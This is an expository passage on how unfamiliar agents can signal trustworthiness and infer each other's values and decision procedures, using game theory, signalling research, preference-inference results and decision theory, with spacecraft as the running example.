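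In the standard models, the sacrifice that distinguishes honest senders from dishonest ones depends on which types of sender are possible, not on how common each type is. Sobel considers this unreasonable, since honest senders must make the full sacrifice even if dishonest ones are extremely rare. But it is also an advantage for strangers like the spacecraft, which have no shared estimate of how common exploiters are and don't need one to calculate the sacrifice.

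Requiring courtship or gifts at the start of each partnership can also make cooperation the better choice for an agent that would otherwise exploit its partners. *Building trust by wasting time* (Bergstrom, Kerr and Lachmann, 2006) presents a model in which an agent can earn 2 per round by cooperating with the same partner, or 3 by exploiting it. An exploited partner leaves, and the agent has to spend time finding another. If each round takes ten days and finding a new partner takes two, a cooperator earns 2 every ten days and an exploiter earns 3 every twelve days, which is better. If partners insist on six days of courtship first, the exploiter earns 3 every eighteen days and would do better to cooperate. The courtship produces nothing, but an exploiter has to repeat it with every new partner. Gifts can have the same effect, and they work best if they are expensive for the giver and nearly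 useless to the receiver, who might otherwise collect gifts and leave.

However, a signal's honesty depends on the trade-off a sender would face by exaggerating, not on the signal's cost. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) rejected Zahavi's claim that signals are honest because they are costly. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) then proved, in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, that an honest signal can be stable even if sending it is free or benefits the sender. At the standard payoffs, a signal that would lower an exploiter's payoff by 3 but leave a reciprocator's unchanged would separate the two even in a single meeting, with no waste.

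Experiments with people also give reason for caution about expensive signals. The research group LEVYNA ran three studies with more than 2,200 participants. Under time pressure, expensive signals of commitment distinguished cooperators from selfish people more clearly, but they did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had longer to think, cooperators more often chose cheap signals, and these predicted cooperation better.

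### When the sender's costs are unknown

A receiver can use a costly signal only if it knows roughly how much each type of sender would give up to send it. An employer knows how hard it is to earn a degree, but an agent that sees an unfamiliar spacecraft melt down a tonne of metal can't tell whether the other side is making a sacrifice or disposing of scrap. It might also overlook a sacrifice that mattered a great deal to the sender.

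Doubt about whether a sacrifice is real quickly weakens it as a signal. Suppose a craft thinks the sender is equally likely to be a reciprocator or an exploiter, then sees a sacrifice that would deter every exploiter if it were as large as it appears. If there is a 40% chance that the sender gives up nothing, exploiters would make the sacrifice 40% of the time, assuming that reciprocators always do. The probability that the sender is a reciprocator then rises from 50% to only 71%, which is too low for the Stag Hunt with a threshold of three quarters.

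The sender can reduce the doubt by giving up something with general physical uses, such as energy or propellant. Almost any agent that acts on the world needs energy, whatever it is trying to achieve, so burning propellant is probably a loss to it. But the size of the loss depends on how much the agent has left, and the receiver may not be able to see a large reserve. Time has a different advantage, since nobody can get it back. Bergstrom and colleagues make this point about courtship between people or animals, whose lives are short, but a craft built to last a million years might give up a year with little loss.

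It may be better for the sender to give up the same thing an exploiter would hope to gain. Suppose the worry is that the other craft will take a canister of water and leave. If it first vents two canisters' worth of its own water into space, it will end up with less water than it started with, even if it then cheats. The receiver can work this out without knowing how much the other craft values water. This approach seems to me the most useful, but it covers only the temptation the receiver has thought of. It fails if the other craft is after the receiver's fuel or wants to destroy the receiver.

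A sender can prove some facts by showing them, so the receiver need not judge the signal by what the sender gave up to send it. Sobel gives the example of a pianist who can prove by playing that she has a certain level of skill, but can't prove that she has no more, since she might be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, a craft can prove that it has spare metal by displaying it, but can't easily prove that it has no weapon. A craft could verify more about another by reading its program, if it could understand the program.

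### The secret handshake

Cooperators might also use a signal to find each other and ignore everyone else. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) describes how such a signal could spread through a population, an idea now known as the secret handshake.

In a large population where every agent defects, each gets 1 per meeting at the standard payoffs. A mutant appears that displays a new signal, cooperates with anyone else who displays it, and defects against the rest. It gets 1 against the defectors and 2 against other mutants. If such mutants make up 10% of the population and agents meet at random, they average 1.1 and the defectors average 1, so the mutants spread.

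Then a mimic appears that displays the signal and always defects. While mimics are rare, each gets 3 from the 10% who cooperate with it and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.2. Mimics therefore spread faster than the cooperators, until the signal no longer predicts cooperation and defection returns. Robson concluded that a population can reach the better outcome of a single Prisoner's Dilemma temporarily but not permanently. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that displays the signal and then hunts hare gets 3, while an honest one gets 4, so mimics gain nothing and cooperation can last.

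*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) reports a similar pattern when sending a signal lowers the sender's payoff. Its 1,800 simulated agents could choose from 100 signals, each of which deducted a fixed amount of up to 0.5 points. Agents inherited both a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for responding to each one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, signals that brought about cooperation became common, but exploiters then adopted them, and they lost their effect and were replaced by new signals. In most meetings, one agent cooperated and the other defected. In the Stag Hunt, nearly all agents cooperated, and the population settled on a few signals with small deductions. The deductions could not deter exploiters because each signal's deduction was the same for every agent, and even the largest was small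 compared with the 2 points an agent could gain by betraying a cooperator.

Handshakes can also prevent cooperation between agents of different origins. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) reports simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which some strategies evolved to use their opening moves as a handshake. One defected, then cooperated, and kept cooperating only with partners that opened the same way. Such strategies were good at keeping newcomers out. But a cooperative stranger that doesn't know the handshake looks like an enemy, and two groups with different handshakes would defect against each other even if both were willing to cooperate.

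### Free signals among neighbours

Mimics do less damage when agents deal repeatedly with the same few neighbours. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated 2,500 agents in a game with two stages. Each agent first sends a free signal of cooperation or stays silent. Then each decides whether to pay a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. The exchange of canisters has the same form, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the partner signals, and what to do if the partner is silent, so there are eight:

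| Strategy | Own signal | If partner signals | If partner is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | signal | cooperate | cooperate |
| Conditional cooperation | signal | cooperate | defect |
| Paradoxical cooperation | signal | defect | cooperate |
| Strategic defection | signal | defect | defect |
| Silent cooperation | silence | cooperate | cooperate |
| Conditional defection | silence | cooperate | defect |
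| Specious cooperation | silence | defect | cooperate |
| Unconditional defection | silence | defect | defect |

Song and colleagues deduct a small amount from each agent's payoff for reasoning, unless the agent always cooperates or always defects. From time to time, an agent compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and tends to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earns more. Occasionally it instead adopts one of the eight strategies at random, which they call exploration.

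Exploration sets off a cycle. Conditional cooperators can invade a population of unconditional defectors because they cooperate with each other and refuse to help silent agents. Once most agents signal and cooperate, unconditional cooperators do better, since they get the same benefits without the effort of reasoning. Specious cooperators then exploit them by staying silent and accepting help without returning it. But specious cooperators help silent partners, so unconditional defectors can exploit them, and the cycle starts again. While cooperation lasts, conditional cooperators surround and protect clusters of more trusting agents.

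Average cooperation was highest when agents explored in about one update in 1,000. In runs that started with universal defection, the population never escaped it at an exploration rate of one in 100,000. At one in 10,000, cooperation peaked at high levels, but with long periods of defection between peaks. At one in 100 or more, random changes broke up the clusters before they could grow. A moderate penalty for reasoning also helped unconditional cooperators, because it also applied to agents that signalled and then defected.

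These results depend on who meets whom. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed completely without exploration and barely rose with it. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) reports a similar failure with the same eight strategies, in which strategic and unconditional defectors took over when reasoning did not reduce payoffs and agents strongly favoured successful strategies. On networks with a few highly connected agents, cooperation was nearly universal without exploration, and exploration reduced it.

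The simulations also used a milder conflict than the spacecraft face. Song and colleagues measure its strength as what a helper gives up divided by the net gain when both help, and they tested values up to 0.3. At the standard payoffs the value is 1 ÷ (2 − 1) = 1. Exploration had little effect when the conflict was strong, so there is no reason to expect it to make free signals work at the standard payoffs. Two spacecraft that meet once also have no neighbours to form a cluster with.

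### Learning which marks predict trustworthiness

An agent can also judge strangers by their visible features without assuming that those features have an agreed meaning. Janssen (2008), in *Evolution of cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled agents that display several symbols and learn from experience which ones help predict whether a partner is trustworthy. An agent that doubts its partner can withdraw instead of playing. In this model, agents evolved to cooperate even in single meetings, and the result held under considerable rates of mutation and error.

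The option to withdraw makes learning safer because an agent can turn down a partner it distrusts without defecting. But the agents in the model can learn only because they meet many partners and find out how each one behaves. The first craft from an unknown star would come with no record of past behavior. Even a mark that has reliably predicted trustworthiness among familiar craft might be an accident of design on this one, or an exploiter might have copied it after watching which craft others trust.

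## How can a game reveal what an agent wants?

A game can reveal what an agent wants if agents with different values would play it differently. Suppose one spacecraft wants to know whether the other cares about its welfare. It would learn nothing from the debris game, in which they share whatever they find, because a selfish partner would search just as hard as a kind one. It would learn more from a game in which helping the other player requires giving something up. A test game is one that an observer picks in order to learn what another agent wants.

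In *Modeling the Modeler*, Payró and Piermont (2024) describe an analyst who offers a subject some options and sees which one it takes. The choice rules out all the values that would have led the subject to choose differently. Payró and Piermont argue that an experiment's worth should depend only on what it could identify, so two experiments that would divide the possibilities in the same way are equally good. If the analyst wants to reduce uncertainty, the best yes-or-no test is one whose two answers are equally likely, and a test whose result the analyst could have predicted with certainty is worth nothing.

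### Measuring regard for another agent

Let α be the weight an agent gives to another agent's payoff, so that it values each outcome at

own payoff + α × other's payoff

Let α be the weight an agent gives the other's payoff relative to its own. An agent with α = 0 cares only about itself, one with α = 1 cares equally about both, and one with a negative α would give something up to hurt the other. Suppose an agent can choose between (5, 5), which gives each of them 5, and (6, 1), which gives it 6 and the other 1. It values these at 5 + 5α and 6 + α, so choosing (5, 5) shows that α is above 1/4. Choosing (5, 5) over (7, 1) shows that α is above 1/2, because the agent gives up 2 to provide the other with 4 more.

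More games narrow the range. If α is somewhere between 0 and 1, a series might go like this:

| Alternative to (5, 5) | Agent's choice | Remaining range for α |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | (5, 5) | 1/4 to 1 |
| (7, 1) | (5, 5) | 1/2 to 1 |
| (8, 1) | (8, 1) | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| (7.5, 1) | (5, 5) | 5/8 to 3/4 |

The game with (6, 1) was unnecessary, since the next one set a higher limit. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the observer learns fastest by choosing each game to halve the remaining range. Ten games would then narrow α to within about a thousandth.

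The canister exchange tests the same threshold as (7, 1). At the standard payoffs, releasing a canister lowers a craft's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other craft does. If only these payoffs influence its choice, a craft that releases its canister in a single meeting therefore has an α above 1/2.

This arithmetic assumes that each unit is worth the same to an agent no matter how much it already has. But a craft with nearly full tanks can easily give up two litres of water, and an observer might mistake this for kindness.

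The arithmetic also assumes that the agent expects its choice to have no later effects. Suppose the agent expects a generous choice to bring a later benefit worth g, either because the other will trust it or because the other won't retaliate. Choosing (5, 5) over (7, 1) then shows only that α is above (2 − g)/4. If g is more than 2, the agent may not care about the other at all. At the standard payoffs, being trusted for one round is worth 2 to an exploiter, so the prospect of one such round would offset the 2 it gives up here.

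Experimenters who study people can reduce g by keeping choices anonymous, but anonymity is impossible when only two agents are present. The observer can instead make the agent give up more to be generous. If g is at most 2, choosing (5, 5) over (9, 1) still shows that α is above 1/2. This works only if the observer can put an upper limit on g, which is hard if the agent may be preparing a much larger betrayal.

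An agent's regard for another may also depend on how the other has behaved. In models of reciprocal preferences, α rises after kind treatment and falls after unkind treatment, so a single test measures only the agent's present regard for this partner. An observer could distinguish reciprocity from unconditional kindness by running the same test before and after giving the agent a gift. If the agent takes (7, 1) before the gift and (5, 5) after it, its α has probably risen from below 1/2 to above it. The gift would have to be small, because a large one might make the agent more generous simply by making it richer.

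### Games in which no move is marked as cooperative

These choices are easy to interpret because one option is plainly more generous. In most situations, the options aren't labeled as cooperative or uncooperative, and some strategies can't work without such labels. An agent playing Tit for Tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, so it has to know which moves count as cooperation.

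Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, studied two agents that play a series of randomly generated games. In each game, each agent has 16 moves, and each of the 256 combinations gives each agent a random payoff between 0 and 1. Both agents can see all the payoffs, and they play each game only once. Damer (2019), in *Cooperation in Games*, explains that an agent can't judge its partner by results alone, because the partner chose its move without knowing what the agent would do, so a good result may be an accident.

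Damer and Gini give each agent an attitude, a number from −1 to 1 that has the same role as α. The agent adds its attitude times the other's payoff to its own payoff in every cell, and then looks for an equilibrium of this modified game. It plays its part in that equilibrium but receives its payoff from the original game. At the standard payoffs, an agent with an attitude of 0.6 would work with these numbers:

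| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 | 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Defect | 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 3 | 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other does, and the agent has worked this out without anyone telling it which move is cooperative. In Damer's random games, two agents raised their average payoff from 0.80 to 0.87 when both adopted an attitude of 0.2, and to 0.90 when both adopted an attitude of 1, so a little regard for each other brought most of the benefit.

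The agents can't just announce their attitudes. Damer found that an indifferent agent gained most by claiming an attitude of 1, and that a partner nearly always lost by believing that claim. Each agent therefore has to use the other's moves to estimate the other's attitude, what the other believes about the agent's own attitude, and how the other picks an equilibrium when a game has several. The belief matters because a partner that expects hostility will play differently from one that expects kindness.

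The agent starts with 400 guesses, each a combination of values for these three unknowns, and gives them equal weight. After every game, it updates the weights from the partner's move, using the same rule as Goel and colleagues' agent in Overcooked. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the agent draws 400 new ones, most of them small random variations on the successful guesses. Statisticians call this method a particle filter.

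A partner's move is informative here only if it is more likely under some guesses than others. Damer and Gini found that the estimates of attitude and belief became more accurate as the number of available moves per game increased, because an agent that picks one of 16 moves also rejects 15 others.

Finally, the agent sets its own attitude 0.1 above its estimate of the partner's, but never below 0 or above 1. Against an indifferent partner, it settles at about 0.1 and loses little. When both agents follow this rule, each tries to be slightly kinder than the other, so their attitudes rise until they cooperate fully. The lower limit prevents an agent from reducing its own payoff to take revenge.

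The method needs few games, while some other learning methods that Damer and Gini discuss need thousands of rounds of a single game. They tested the method over series of 100 games in which the partner's attitude could change without notice. The agent could still learn something useful when the partner switched to a new random attitude once every 20 games on average, but not when it switched once every four.

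The method's main weakness for strangers is that it assumes a lot. Both agents already know each other's payoffs in every game, so they only have to learn how much the other cares about them, not what else it wants. The particle filter also can't learn a strategy that none of its guesses describes. Damer suggests that if payoffs are unknown, the guesses could instead be about how much a partner values different goods. One spacecraft could then estimate what water and metal are worth to the other, as long as it had thought of the right goods. Still, an indifferent partner can exploit the method by accepting the small extra kindness and never returning it.

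### Paying agents to reveal their payoffs

An observer can learn agents' payoffs if it can change the game. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, imagine an observer who watches agents play the same game repeatedly and can pay them for particular moves. The observer knows which moves the agents have, but all it knows about their payoffs is that they lie between 0 and 1. The agents only have to learn without regret, which means that in the long run each does at least about as well on average as if it had always made the single move that was best in hindsight. They don't have to play an equilibrium or know their own payoffs at the start.

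Raising the payment for a move until the agent switches to it may not reveal what the agent wants, because a learning agent responds to its whole history and may keep making the same move for many rounds after the payments change. Zhang and colleagues' observer instead offers payments that always add up to the same total across the agent's possible moves. After each round, it shifts a little of the payment from the moves the agent favoured to the others.

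Suppose a craft can mine ice, which is worth 0.7 to it, or metal, which is worth 0.3. The observer starts by offering 1 for either. The craft mostly mines ice, so the observer lowers the payment for ice and raises the payment for metal. On average, the payments approach 0.8 for ice and 1.2 for metal. At those payments, either job is worth 1.5 to the craft, so it has no reason to prefer one. The difference between the payments, 0.4, is how much more the craft values ice than metal.

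When there are several agents, the observer studies them one at a time. It signals to the others what to play and pays them enough to comply. Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent learns without regret under each signal separately, so the signals also keep an agent's earlier experience from distorting the measurement.

They proved that this procedure can estimate the payoffs as accurately as the observer likes, whichever no-regret learning method the agents use. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and no procedure can avoid this in general. The number of rounds also grows as a power of the number of combinations of moves, which is 1,024 for ten agents with two moves each.

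However, the observer learns only how an agent compares its own moves. In the exchange of canisters, keeping a canister is worth 1 more to a craft than releasing it, whatever the other craft does. The observer could discover this, but not whether the craft wants the other's canister. The craft would behave the same way if that canister were worthless, because its move doesn't affect whether it receives one. To learn what the canister is worth to the craft, the observer would have to make receiving it depend on the craft's move, for example by offering canisters as rewards.

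Learning without regret is a fairly mild assumption, since many learning methods satisfy it. But a far-sighted agent might not, because it could accept less now to change what the observer offers later. The assumption about payments is more doubtful for an agent of unknown origin. The observer has to know of something that reliably adds to the agent's payoff before it knows anything else about the agent's values.

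An agent may also have reasons to hide its values. Zhang and colleagues show that once an observer has learned the agents' values, it can use payments and signals to steer those agents towards outcomes it prefers. Even a craft that is willing to cooperate might not want a stranger to have that power.

### Choosing moves for the information they yield

A player can also learn through its own moves, without paying anyone. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, study games in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. The leader knows the general form of the follower's costs but not some of the numbers in it. It assumes that the follower tends to choose responses with low costs but sometimes makes mistakes:

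probability of a response ∝ exp(−λ × cost of that response to the follower)

The number λ measures how reliably the follower chooses well. If λ is 0, the follower chooses at random, and if λ is very large, it almost always makes its best response.

The leader picks the move that offers the most Fisher information, which measures how sharply the response probabilities would change if the unknown numbers were slightly different. It then observes the response, updates its estimates and picks again.

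The same idea applies to measuring α. Suppose the leader offers a choice between (5, 5) and (5 + c, 1), λ is 1, and the leader's current estimate of α is 1/2. If the follower treats a higher value as a lower cost, the probability p that it chooses (5, 5) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(c − 4α)), and the Fisher information about α is 16 × p × (1 − p). At c = 2, both choices are equally likely and the information is 4. At c = 4, the follower chooses (5, 5) about 12% of the time and the information is about 1.7, so the leader would need more than twice as many rounds to estimate α equally well.

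The most informative move may also have a high cost for the leader. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider a leader that balances its own expected cost against the information it would gain, and gives information less weight as the rounds go on.

With either rule, the leader's estimates provably approach the true values as the number of rounds grows without limit. If the costs are quadratic, the leader that balances cost and information also approaches the move it would make if it knew the follower's costs. There is no such theory for a limited number of rounds, only simulations. With three unknown numbers and 20 rounds, informative moves produced less variable estimates than random ones. In simulations of 100 rounds, a leader that explored was usually closer to its best move early on than one that never explored, but the one that never explored caught up later.

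These guarantees require the leader to know λ and the form of the follower's costs. They also require that different values of the unknown numbers lead to different behaviour whatever the leader does. A leader that overlooked something the follower cares about could become more and more confident in a wrong estimate. A leader that didn't know λ generally couldn't work out both λ and the size of the costs, because doubling λ and halving every cost leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

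### Many explanations for the same behaviour

This confusion between λ and the follower's costs is a mild case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the same behaviour fits many different pairs of values and decision procedure, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. In their setup, the observer tries to explain this behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents the agent's values, and a planner, which represents its decision procedure.

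Any values at all will fit if the observer pairs them with a suitable decision procedure. The proof is very short. Take any reward function, and pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the behaviour in question. Suppose a craft behaves exactly as an agent with α = 0.6 would, choosing (5, 5) over (7, 1) but (8, 1) over (5, 5). Here are four explanations:

| Values | Decision procedure |
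|---|---|
| Own payoff + 0.6 × other's payoff | Choose the outcome it values most |
| The exact opposite, so that every gain to either craft is bad | Choose the outcome it values least |
| None | Follow fixed habits |
| A reward for making whatever move it does make | Choose the most rewarding move |

All four predict the same choices in every future game, so no test game can separate them.

Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the agent's values and its decision procedure. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the agent's behaviour, and a program that does so needs only a few extra lines to describe fixed habits, or a reward for every move the agent makes. These accounts are therefore among the simplest in any reasonable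 programming language. The account with opposite values is about as simple as the original, because it only reverses the values and then reverses the choice.

A realistic account of a human would also have to describe human errors in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic account longer than the empty ones. They do not prove this, but the tie between values and their opposites does not depend on it.

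The result is less damaging to a modus vivendi than it may appear, because a craft that only wants to know whether the other will keep an agreement needs to predict its behaviour, and all four explanations give the same predictions. But in practice the craft has seen only a few games and has to guess how the other would play the rest, normally by assuming it has certain values and working out how it would then act.

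Golden-rule reciprocity is more vulnerable, because a craft that had the other's values backwards would do harm by trying to help. If the craft assumes nothing about the other's rationality, then whatever it does, the other's behaviour will fit some set of values under which the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational or which values are likely. Observation alone can't supply them. The usual assumption is that agents choose what they value most, apart from random mistakes. Chen and colleagues rely on it, and so does the calculation of α. It rules out the explanation that the agent has the opposite values. Defining values as what an agent's choices aim at also rules out that explanation, so even that definition contains a normative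 assumption.

A rational agent could value making exactly the moves it makes, so the observer has to assume both that the agent is rational and that it values outcomes, such as having water, instead of the moves themselves.

For an agent of unknown origin, these assumptions are reasonable in some situations and weak in others. A craft that has travelled between stars probably has reliable ways of reaching distant goals, or its makers did. It may still play an unfamiliar game with a stranger badly, or follow a simple rule that its makers never expected it to use in such a game. An observer can use games to test how an agent decides, but can only compare decision procedures that the observer has thought of.

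Researchers who study people can also estimate particular errors, such as short-sightedness, together with the person's preferences. But their lists of likely errors come from human psychology. People often agree about what another person wants, even though behaviour alone isn't enough to determine this. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions about each other that they did not learn from observation. An observer has no reason to expect those assumptions to fit an agent with a different origin.

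An assumption about a single good may be more useful to strangers. If one craft assumes that energy is good for the other, it can rule out the possibilities that the other has opposite values or none at all. It can then measure how much the other values everything else by offering energy as an incentive, as Zhang and colleagues' observer does. That energy is good is probably the safest assumption to make about an unknown agent, for the same reason that propellant is a good thing to sacrifice as a signal. The offers could still fail, since a cautious craft may see an unfamiliar gift as a threat.

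Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. She makes the same move in both cases, even though her values are opposite.

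If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation is right. A program that wants money would estimate the chance of winning from the cards and call if it was high, while one that wants to please Bob would estimate that chance from his behaviour and call if it was low. Another game, such as one where Alice already knows Bob's cards, might also distinguish the explanations, but only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

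Reading the code works only if the observer knows what each part stands for. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, the variables have names that refer to the cards and to Bob's behaviour. In an unfamiliar spacecraft's program, a number that rises when another craft approaches might represent danger, an opportunity to trade or just how close that craft is.

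## How can a game reveal how an agent decides?

Two agents can want the same things and still play differently if they have different decision procedures. Suppose two spacecraft care only about their own payoffs, and each plays one round of the canister exchange against an exact copy of itself. The first craft reasons that keeping its canister is worth 1 more whatever the copy does, so it keeps the canister. Its copy reasons the same way, and both get 1. The second craft reasons that its copy will make the same choice it does, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each. It releases its canister, its copy does too, and both get 2. An observer who knew only that both craft were selfish could not have predicted this difference.

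### Causal and evidential decision theory

The first craft follows causal decision theory and the second follows evidential decision theory. Both theories multiply each possible payoff by a probability and add the results, but they use different probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal reasoner counts only the ways an option would cause an outcome. An evidential reasoner asks what it would expect to happen if it learned it had chosen that option.

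Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates, and q the probability that it makes the same move as the original. At the standard payoffs, the two theories value the moves like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2p | 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p |
| Evidential | 2q | 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q |

The craft's move has no effect on its copy's, so a causal reasoner assumes the same probability p that the copy cooperates, whichever move it considers, and finds that defecting is always better by 1. An evidential reasoner cooperates with its copy if q, the probability that both make the same move, is above three quarters. Against a stranger whose choice has no connection with its own, the evidential reasoner also uses the same p for both moves, and defects.

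The dispute between these theories began with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a sealed box, either alone or with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the sealed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential reasoner expects $990,000 from the sealed box alone and $11,000 from both. A causal reasoner takes both, because the money is already there or not, and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) presents these as seemingly valid arguments with contradictory conclusions.

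Some philosophers doubt that the problem could arise for a rational agent. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) challenges anyone who thinks the problem undermines evidential decision theory to describe a complete case in which the agent would have good reason to believe the required probabilities. Computer programs are promising candidates for such a case, since two copies of a deterministic program produce the same output from the same input. But two identical spacecraft on opposite sides of a moon would receive different inputs, so they might choose differently.

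### A battery of four tests

An observer could use these differences to test an unfamiliar agent. In each test, the agent plays one round at the standard payoffs and knows what kind of partner it has. It first plays a stranger and then a copy of itself, with both players moving at once. It then moves second against a stranger, once after seeing the stranger cooperate and once after seeing the stranger defect.

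| Agent | Stranger | Copy | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Selfish causal reasoner | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Selfish evidential reasoner | defect | cooperate | defect | defect |
| Reciprocator | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| Altruist with α above 1/2 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
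| Constant cooperator | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |

The selfish evidential reasoner cooperates only with the copy, whose move it can't see. When it has already seen its partner's move, its own choice gives it no further evidence about that move, so it defects and takes the extra point. The altruist cooperates even after a defection, because when it releases its canister it still loses only 1 point and its partner gains 2. The table assumes that the reciprocator starts by cooperating. A more cautious reciprocator would defect against the stranger but still cooperate after seeing cooperation.

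An observer can learn as much from two tests as from all four by choosing the second test based on the result of the first. If all six types are equally likely, the observer should begin by having the agent move second, after the other player has cooperated, because half the types would cooperate and half would defect. If the agent cooperates, the observer should next test how it responds to a defection, which will show whether it is a reciprocator. If it defects, the game against a copy of itself will show whether it is an evidential reasoner.

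They leave two pairs of types that the observer can't tell apart. To distinguish a constant defector from a selfish causal reasoner, the observer can let the agent move first against a partner that the agent knows will copy its move. Cooperating then brings the agent 2 and defecting brings it 1, so the causal reasoner cooperates and the constant defector does not. To distinguish a constant cooperator from an altruist, the observer can use a canister that is worth 3 to the agent and only 2 to the other. The constant cooperator still releases it, but the altruist keeps it unless its α is above 3/2.

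Cooperation with a copy has another possible explanation. A causal reasoner might care about its copies, with an α above 1/2 for them and 0 for strangers. It would then make the same four moves as the selfish evidential reasoner. So would a selfish agent that follows functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. Such an agent asks which output of its decision rule would lead to the best result, given that its copies and anyone who predicts it are working from the same rule. The observer can separate all three by letting the agent move second against its copy:

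| Agent | After copy cooperates | After copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish evidential reasoner | defect | defect |
| Selfish functional reasoner | cooperate | defect |
| Causal reasoner that cares about copies | cooperate | cooperate |

The functional reasoner returns cooperation because its copy, which moves first, can work out what the reasoner will do. If their shared rule is to return cooperation, the copy cooperates and each gets 2. If the rule is to keep everything, the copy expects this and defects, and each gets 1.

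The observer may not be able to arrange a game against a copy. It can't build a second craft of unknown design, and if it tells the agent that the partner is a copy, the agent may not believe the claim. The test is easier with software. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine language models always cooperated when told that their partner was 100% similar to them.

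Agents also make mistakes. A constant defector and a selfish evidential reasoner differ in only one of the four tests. If they are equally likely and each makes the wrong move one time in ten, one act of cooperation with a copy raises the probability that the agent is an evidential reasoner to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. Repetition doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake every time. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that in this game, six language models that reasoned before answering chose the option listed first 61% to 82% of the time. An observer should therefore change the order and names of the moves between tests.

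### Reconstructing a hidden program

An observer can watch an agent play and write a program that makes the same moves, instead of testing for a fixed list of types. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. Its 75 hidden targets were programs that language models had written for tournaments in five games: Halite, Poker, RoboCode, RobotRumble and BattleSnake, in which a program steers a snake around a board in search of food. Rahmani and colleagues chose the 15 strongest of 40 programs in each game because weaker ones often followed trivial rules, such as always folding in poker.

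The learner, a language model, couldn't see the target's code. It started with a simple working program and had five rounds to improve it. In each round, it received records of the target playing 20 opponents and a list of positions where its own program would have moved differently. It could also write up to five opponents, called probes, and watch the target play them. It couldn't place the target directly in a chosen position, so it had to write a probe whose play would lead there.

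In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 concluded that the target avoided dangerous squares and headed for the nearest food. It then looked at a position where a vertical and a horizontal move would each bring the snake closer to food. Only such positions could show how the target broke ties. The target seemed to prefer vertical moves.

To score a reconstruction, Rahmani and colleagues let the target play new games and compared its move in every position with the move the reconstruction would make. The distance between two moves runs from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. In BattleSnake, any wrong direction counts as 1. Poker allows partial credit, so for a player with 1,000 chips, raising by 90 instead of 100 counts as about 0.015, while folding instead counts as 1. The final score compares the learner's best round with its starting program:

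share of distance closed = 1 − (average distance in best round ÷ average distance of starting program)

If the starting program had an average distance of 0.60 and the learner's best version had 0.15, the learner would have reduced the average distance by 75%.

The twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap, with GPT-oss-120b the lowest and GPT-5 the highest. With a different coding tool and more reasoning, GPT-5.5 reached 83%. Programs that played better were not noticeably harder to reconstruct. Counting only the best round makes the learners look somewhat more reliable than they were, because the last version was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of targets, depending on the model.

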